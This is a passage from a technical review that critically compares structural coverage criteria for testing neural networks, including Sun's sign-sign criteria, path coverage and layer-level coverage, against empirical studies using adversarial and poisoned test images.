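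Other inputs show a real effect of n2,1. When the input changes from (0.25, −0.1) to (0, −0.1), n2,2 stays at 0.2 and n2,3 stays off, while the output of n2,1 drops from 0.9 to 0. This lowers the sum in n3,1 from 0.4 to −1.4. SS coverage counts this pair of inputs the same as (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). A stricter criterion could separate the two pairs by also limiting how much the neighbours' values may change.

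Choosing inputs that are close together, as linear programming does, limits how much the neighbouring neurons can change, but it can also shrink the change in the condition neuron. A ReLU neuron's output falls gradually to zero as the neuron switches off. If its sum goes from 0.01 to −0.01, its output falls by only 0.01, and small changes in dozens of neighbours can easily outweigh that. How often SS attributes a change to the wrong neuron in trained networks is an open question, but a high score alone can't rule it out.

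### Later measurements of the four criteria

In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), researchers outside Sun's group tested SS directly. SS required too much computation for their main study, so they ran a small experiment on one network, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They built 200 suites of 1,000 images and compared each suite's SS score with its share of adversarial images from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Suites with more adversarial images tended to have lower SS coverage (Spearman rank correlation of −0.54).

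If adversarial images stand for faults, a tester would want the opposite correlation. But as *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) points out, a suite made entirely of edge cases may expose many faults while covering little. The negative correlation is good evidence against using SS to predict how many failures a suite of fixed size contains, at least for this network and attack. It is weaker evidence against using SS to look for gaps in a suite.

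In a later, broader evaluation, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced DNNCov, a tool that computes NC, several DeepGauge criteria and all four of Sun's. They note that earlier evaluations had left out the MC/DC family, which is true apart from the small 2020 experiment. They first measured coverage on the standard test sets of five networks, with the NC threshold set to zero. The three LeNets classify digits, ResNet20 classifies CIFAR-10 photos, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

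| Network | NC | SS | SV | VS | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 5.77% | 63.46% | 23.08% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.58% | 44.17% | 35.68% | 58.20% | 67.21% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.12% | 10.62% | 8.40% | 13.71% | 15.23% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 24.66% | 51.58% | 52.20% | 99.63% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 67.65% | 27.60% | 28.65% | 41.67% | 46.88% |

SS is clearly harder to satisfy than NC, as Sun's group had argued, but that doesn't make it more informative. A low score may mean that the suite has missed important behaviour, or that hardly any inputs could meet the requirements. To make the measurement practical on large networks, DNNCov pairs up feature maps, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of an image. Under Sun's original definition, every neuron in such a group would have to change sign while no others did, and two ordinary photos will rarely differ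 in that way.

Usman and colleagues then ran three experiments with digit classifiers to see whether coverage rises when a suite gets better. In the first, every suite had 800 images, with between one and ten different digits. In the second, they replaced up to 10% of a suite of 1,000 clean images with adversarial ones. In the third, the replacements were poisoned images. The researchers had planted a fault by adding a small white square to 600 training images, so that the network would classify any image with the square as a 7.

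| Criterion | More digits | More adversarial images | More poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (threshold 0) | stays at 100% | about the same | stays at 100% |
| SS | stays at 0% | rises | stays at 0% |
| SV | stays at 0% | rises | falls |
| VS | rises | rises | falls |
| VV | rises | about the same | stays at 100% |

The result for SS in the first column weakens the evidence from the 2019 experiment, in which SS rose with the number of digits. With the size of the suite fixed, SS was zero whether the suite contained one digit or all ten. The two experiments also used different networks, and the earlier one measured single neurons, so the later one is not an exact repeat. But its result makes it more likely that the size of the suite caused much of the earlier rise.

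Even the rises in the table may be small. Usman and colleagues plot each change relative to that criterion's largest change, so a gain of half a percentage point can look the same as a gain of fifty. VV had little room to improve in the first experiment, because in at least one of the five runs it already reached 100% with a single digit.

In the second experiment, SS rose from zero on the clean images to slightly above zero with 10% adversarial images. The reported images came from the strongest of five attack settings, so SS may have responded to the heavy distortion rather than to the wrong answers. Adding equally distorted images that the network still classified correctly would have distinguished between these two explanations.

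The poisoning experiment is the most informative because the researchers knew exactly what the fault was and the tests exposed it. Accuracy fell from 98.52% to 89.60% as the researchers added poisoned images. KMNC, NBC and SNAC rose, but none of Sun's four criteria did. A tester relying on SS or VV could not have told a suite that revealed the fault a hundred times from one that never triggered it.

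The paper concludes that many structural metrics are not sensitive to the diversity of a suite or its ability to find defects. This somewhat overstates the result for diversity, since 11 of the 14 metric versions tested rose with it. Ten rose with adversarial images and only five with poisoned ones. The conclusion fits Sun's four criteria better than the whole group, since none of the four rose in all three experiments and only VS rose in two.

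### Other kinds of network

Sekhon and Fleming (2019) raised different objections in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*. They wrote that Sun's method assumes a fully connected feedforward network and ignores combinations of neurons within a layer, and that Sun's group had tested it only on fairly small networks.

The points about size and full connection don't hold for the later versions of Sun's paper, which include convolutional networks and VGG16. The point about feedforward networks is stronger. A recurrent network uses the same neurons at each step of a sequence, so a tester has to decide whether a condition at one step can be paired with a decision at the next. In 2019, *testRNN* applied coverage-guided testing to recurrent networks, and Sun co-wrote a paper on test metrics for them. Sekhon and Fleming also named attention networks, the type behind today's large language models.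 None of Sun's published experiments with the four criteria covers attention networks.

Sekhon and Fleming's point about combinations is also sound. A neuron's effect on the next layer can depend on which of its neighbours are active, but one example is enough to cover an SS pair. The tests don't have to repeat the change with different neighbours active. Sekhon and Fleming proposed a criterion based on triplets, each made of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. For every two neurons in a triplet, the tests must produce all four combinations of on and off.

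On three LeNet digit classifiers, ten random inputs reached an average of 8.9% on this coverage and 30.5% on NC. After a guided search produced 550 inputs, this coverage was 31% and NC was 98.5%. The search classed 87.8% of those inputs as failures, and Sekhon and Fleming compared this with a maximum of 11% for Sun's method on networks of similar size.

That comparison isn't fair. Their oracle counted disagreements between several networks as failures, while Sun's counted label changes on inputs close to a known image. They also included inputs on which the networks disagreed before the search had altered anything. Like Sun's group, they didn't run the search without its coverage target. Unlike Sun's criteria, theirs isn't meant to show influence, because it records which neurons were on together, not what happened when one of them changed.

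### Sun's later position

Sun has since been more cautious about coverage. The 2020 version of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which Sun co-wrote, calls for careful validation of coverage-based testing. It says that coverage based on neurons "does not examine the actual functionality of DNNs", because a single neuron can rarely change the network's path. Sun and the other authors suggested using sets of neurons instead and described the four criteria as a preliminary step in that direction.

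The 2022 evaluation did group neurons into sets, using feature maps, and SS still failed to respond in two of the three experiments. Grouping neurons by filter is only one option, and other groupings might work better. Usman and colleagues planned to develop metrics that stay linked to the network's structure but also carry meaning, such as patterns of activation across many neurons. In his later talk *Trustworthiness Assurance for Autonomous Software Systems in the AI Era* at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, Sun presented software testing as one of several complementary tools, alongside formal verification and explainable AI.

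## Replies from testing researchers and revised criteria

The experiments of 2019 and 2020 mostly tested whether coverage predicts something else, such as failures or robustness. One reply is that testers measure coverage to find out what their tests have missed, so these experiments addressed the wrong question. On that view, a correlation close to zero is not very surprising. Research on ordinary software gives this reply some support.

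### The comparison with ordinary code

The critics of neural coverage disagreed about the value of code coverage in ordinary programs. Yan and colleagues treated the link between code coverage and software quality as established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cited a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found it weak.

Suite size confounds such studies, because a larger suite usually covers more code and also finds more faults, so the two rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reviews the studies that allowed for this. Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in Java programs once they controlled for size. Namin and Andrews sometimes found a correlation in C and C++ programs. Even these results may overstate the correlation, since a later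 study found that artificially assembled suites give stronger correlations than the original ones.

A weak correlation therefore doesn't make neural coverage worse than code coverage. But code coverage also shows the tester which statements no test has run, and that use doesn't depend on correlation. An uncovered neuron is less informative because, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a neuron can affect the prediction even when it counts as inactive. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a neuron with an output of 0.5 is uncovered, but it still sends 0.5 times a weight to each neuron it feeds.

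High scores can mislead too. KMNC uses each neuron's range on the training data, and every structural criterion depends on weights learned from that same data. If the photos used to train a driving network include no snow, a test suite without snow can still reach 100%. Code coverage similarly can't reveal a forgotten requirement, because no code was written for it.

The latest evidence on this reply is mixed. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some common metrics are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, but were not robust enough in tests of invariability.

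### Suites of equal size

Other researchers replied that the evidence needed checking. Chen's group noticed that researchers proposing new neural criteria had often added adversarial images to a test set, seen coverage rise, and taken this as a sign that the criterion worked, without accounting for the test set's larger size. The group repeated the exercise with KMNC on a digit classifier. Coverage was 61.53% for 5,000 ordinary test images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77%.

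In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues built test suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial images, for nine combinations of network and dataset. NC and four of the DeepGauge criteria rarely had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial images. In suites made only of natural inputs, no criterion reached a moderate correlation with the share of errors. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of natural errors, which left the suites too similar to compare.

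The group later rewrote the study and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, published in a journal in 2024. The new version uses suites of 800 inputs and adds two experiments on six image classifiers. The first varies the number of classes in a suite while keeping its size and share of errors fixed. The second varies the share of errors in suites drawn from only a tenth of the classes, which is a single class for most of the datasets.

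The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlations across the six classifiers and four attacks. LSC (likelihood-based surprise coverage) sorts inputs into bands by surprise adequacy and measures the share of bands that the tests reach.

| Criterion | Errors, all classes present | Number of classes | Errors, a tenth of classes present |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
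| TKNC | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| KMNC | −0.98 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.99 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| LSC | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.99 |

NC and TKNC rose with the number of classes on every network. The correlations in that column make the relationship look stronger than it is, because the researchers calculated them from the median coverage at each of ten levels. Medians hide the variation between suites, and even a tiny but steady rise would give a correlation of 1.

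The link with classes also explains the last column. If every image in a suite is a 4, an image that the network misclassifies as another digit tends to activate neurons that the other 4s don't, so coverage rises. Once the suite contains all ten digits, ordinary images have already covered those neurons and the errors add little.

This pattern is real, but testers may not need coverage to exploit it. They can count the classes in a suite, or the different labels the network predicts, without looking inside the network. The study doesn't compare coverage with such a count. The 2021 paper on black-box testing that warned against counting failures goes further than such counts and judges a suite by the diversity of its inputs.

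The group recommends using structural coverage to generate tests from one class at a time. In a trial with neuron coverage on a digit classifier, they produced more errors when the starting images came from fewer classes. They didn't run the same search without neuron coverage, a control that Sun's experiments also lack.

LSC was the better predictor of errors, but its results depend heavily on the highest surprise score it is set to count. In the 2020 version, lowering this limit to exclude the top 10% of scores changed one of LSC's correlations on a CIFAR-10 network from 0.71 to −0.86. That version also included two networks trained on ImageNet, for which LSC's correlations with the share of adversarial images were between −0.04 and 0.19. The new version has no ImageNet networks, so its better results for LSC don't show that LSC would do better on them.

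Both versions report a correlation of −0.54 from the small experiment on SS. In 2020 the group described it as a correlation with the share of adversarial images, and in the revision as a correlation with the share of errors. The coefficient and p-value are identical, so the revision seems to add no new measurement. The group also didn't test whether SS rises with the number of classes, the test on which the other structural criteria did best. The only evidence on that question from fixed-size test suites is still the 2022 evaluation by Usman, Sun and colleagues, in which SS stayed at zero.

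### Repeating the robustness experiments

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiments of Yan and colleagues and added a dataset of satellite images, a larger network and a second gradient-based attack. They confirmed the main results, finding that robustness did not rise steadily with coverage and that gradient-based attacks fooled the networks more often than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001).

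They also added a comparison that the original study lacked. They divided altered images that a network had misclassified into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, then retrained networks on one group or the other. None of 11 quality measures differed significantly between the two groups of retrained networks, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

This comparison isolates coverage much better than one between DeepHunter and PGD, because both sets of images come from the same tool. It is the most direct evidence so far that choosing training images for their coverage doesn't make a network more robust. Still, a p-value above 0.05 can't rule out a modest benefit, and the paper reports p-values for this comparison but not the size of the differences.

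Yan and colleagues had suggested that PGD training gave little protection against DeepHunter's images because PGD and DeepHunter alter images differently. To test this, Yang and colleagues built a version of DeepHunter that changed only contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels. Training on gradient-based attacks protected models no better against this version than against one that only rotated, shifted, scaled, sheared and blurred images.

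They concluded that coverage-guided tests uncover different defects from gradient-based ones. For DeepHunter's tests, something other than coverage may explain the difference. Brightening a whole image can change its pixels by more than PGD's per-pixel limit allows, so even the restricted tool makes images that PGD training never includes. As in the original study, they did no run without coverage feedback, so the results can't show whether the feedback or the kind of image change explains the difference.

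Retraining also made the networks less accurate on ordinary images, whichever method produced the extra ones (p = 0.002). The study measured NC and the DeepGauge criteria but none of Sun's four.

### Following decision paths

Other researchers accepted much of the criticism and concluded that earlier criteria had measured the wrong thing. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed neuron path coverage in *NPC*, which measures only the neurons that matter most to each decision.

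The method starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's predictions. It distributes the output value for the predicted class backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. The relevance scores in each layer add up to the original output, and a neuron that counted against the prediction gets a negative score.

In each layer, the method then picks the neurons with the highest positive scores until their scores add up to more than a chosen fraction, α, of the output. Suppose the output is 10, α is 0.8 and a layer has four neurons with scores of 5, 4, 2 and −1. The method selects the first two, because their scores add up to 9, which exceeds the threshold of 8. The neurons selected in all the layers make up the input's critical decision path.

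Next, the method finds each training image's path and groups similar paths within each predicted class. It merges each group into one abstract path by keeping the neurons that appear in a large enough share of its paths.

Structure-based neuron path coverage (SNPC) compares a test image's path with each abstract path for the predicted class. The similarity in a layer is the number of neurons the two paths share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the image's path uses neurons a, b and c, and the abstract path uses b, c, d and e, they share two neurons out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. SNPC divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets, 200 in the experiments, and the coverage score is the share of all buckets that the tests reach. An activation-based version (ANPC) compares the neurons' values with those for the most similar training image.

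Xie and colleagues tested whether the paths affect predictions by switching neurons off. At the settings they chose for five combinations of network and dataset, switching off an image's path changed 95.8% to 100% of predictions, while switching off all the other neurons changed 0% to 12.5%. This is direct evidence of influence, which a covered SS pair can't provide, but it applies to the path as a whole and not to each neuron in it.

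The authors then used two of the critics' tests. Following Li and colleagues, they replaced up to 10% of the images in suites of 1,000 with natural errors or adversarial examples. Both versions of path coverage rose in most cases, and more steadily than the older criteria. But the graphs rescale each criterion's changes to its own range, so they don't show how large the rises were.

The other test was output impartiality, one of the three qualities in Harel-Canada's study. These are the correlations for suites of 100 images on three of the networks:

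| Network | NC (threshold 0) | ANPC | SNPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 (digits) | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.72 |
| SADL-2 (CIFAR-10) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| VGG16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

SNPC is clearly better than NC on the first two networks but no better on VGG16, so the abstract's "strongly correlated" claim doesn't hold for every network.

Full coverage is also a strange goal here. The digit classifier has ten classes, with four abstract paths per class and 200 buckets per path, which makes 8,000 buckets per layer. One image can reach at most four of them, so a suite of 1,000 images can't score above 50%. Some buckets can only be reached by an image whose path shares almost nothing with the paths of training images given the same label. Natural images may never produce such a path, and a tester can't tell whether an empty bucket is impossible to reach or the suite just lacks the right image.

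Gerasimou and colleagues proposed a related criterion, importance-driven coverage, in their 2020 work DeepImportance. It uses the same relevance scores to pick a few important neurons, divides each neuron's values into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests produce. Twelve neurons with two clusters each would give 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* reports that the criterion's correlation with the share of errors ranged from −0.78 to 0.84, so choosing neurons by importance is evidently not enough to make coverage a dependable predictor.

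### Measuring whole layers

Yuan and colleagues measure coverage by layer instead of by single neuron. They argue that the layer is the smallest meaningful unit of a network because the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs are often correlated.

Considering neurons together could reveal differences between test suites that NC and KMNC miss. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one suite produces only the outputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), while another also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each neuron takes the same values in both suites, so NC and KMNC give the suites the same score. But the two neurons always rise and fall together in the first suite, while they vary independently in the second.

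Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), treats the outputs of a layer as a cloud of points, one for each test input. It measures how these points are distributed, using the neurons' exact values instead of classifying each neuron as active or inactive. It accounts for correlations between neurons and distinguishes dense regions of the cloud, which represent the layer's usual behaviour, from sparse regions, which represent unusual behaviour. The tester can use the training data to estimate the distribution before testing begins.

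The paper makes two objections to SS that earlier critics had not. Modern networks often normalize the values passing through them, which centres many neurons' outputs near zero. Their signs then flip easily, and it should be rare for exactly one neuron in a layer to change sign. That would fit the low SS scores that Usman and colleagues later measured on ordinary test sets, though nobody has shown that normalization caused them.

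The other objection is that SS takes more computation than NC. To measure NC, a tool can process each new input once and add any newly active neurons to a list. SS needs pairs of inputs, so the ten-thousandth test has to be compared with the 9,999 before it.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks, including some that process text and some that generate images. They report that it correlates strongly with a suite's diversity and with its ability to reveal errors. Using it to guide changes to test inputs led to more errors, more varied errors and more natural-looking inputs. These are close to the qualities that Harel-Canada and colleagues had looked for in NC, and the last result matters most because raising NC had tended to make images less natural. The evidence for using NLC to guide test generation is therefore stronger than it was for NC. It offers little support for Sun's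 criteria, however, because NLC is not based on the idea they share with MC/DC, that a test should isolate the effect of one condition on one decision.
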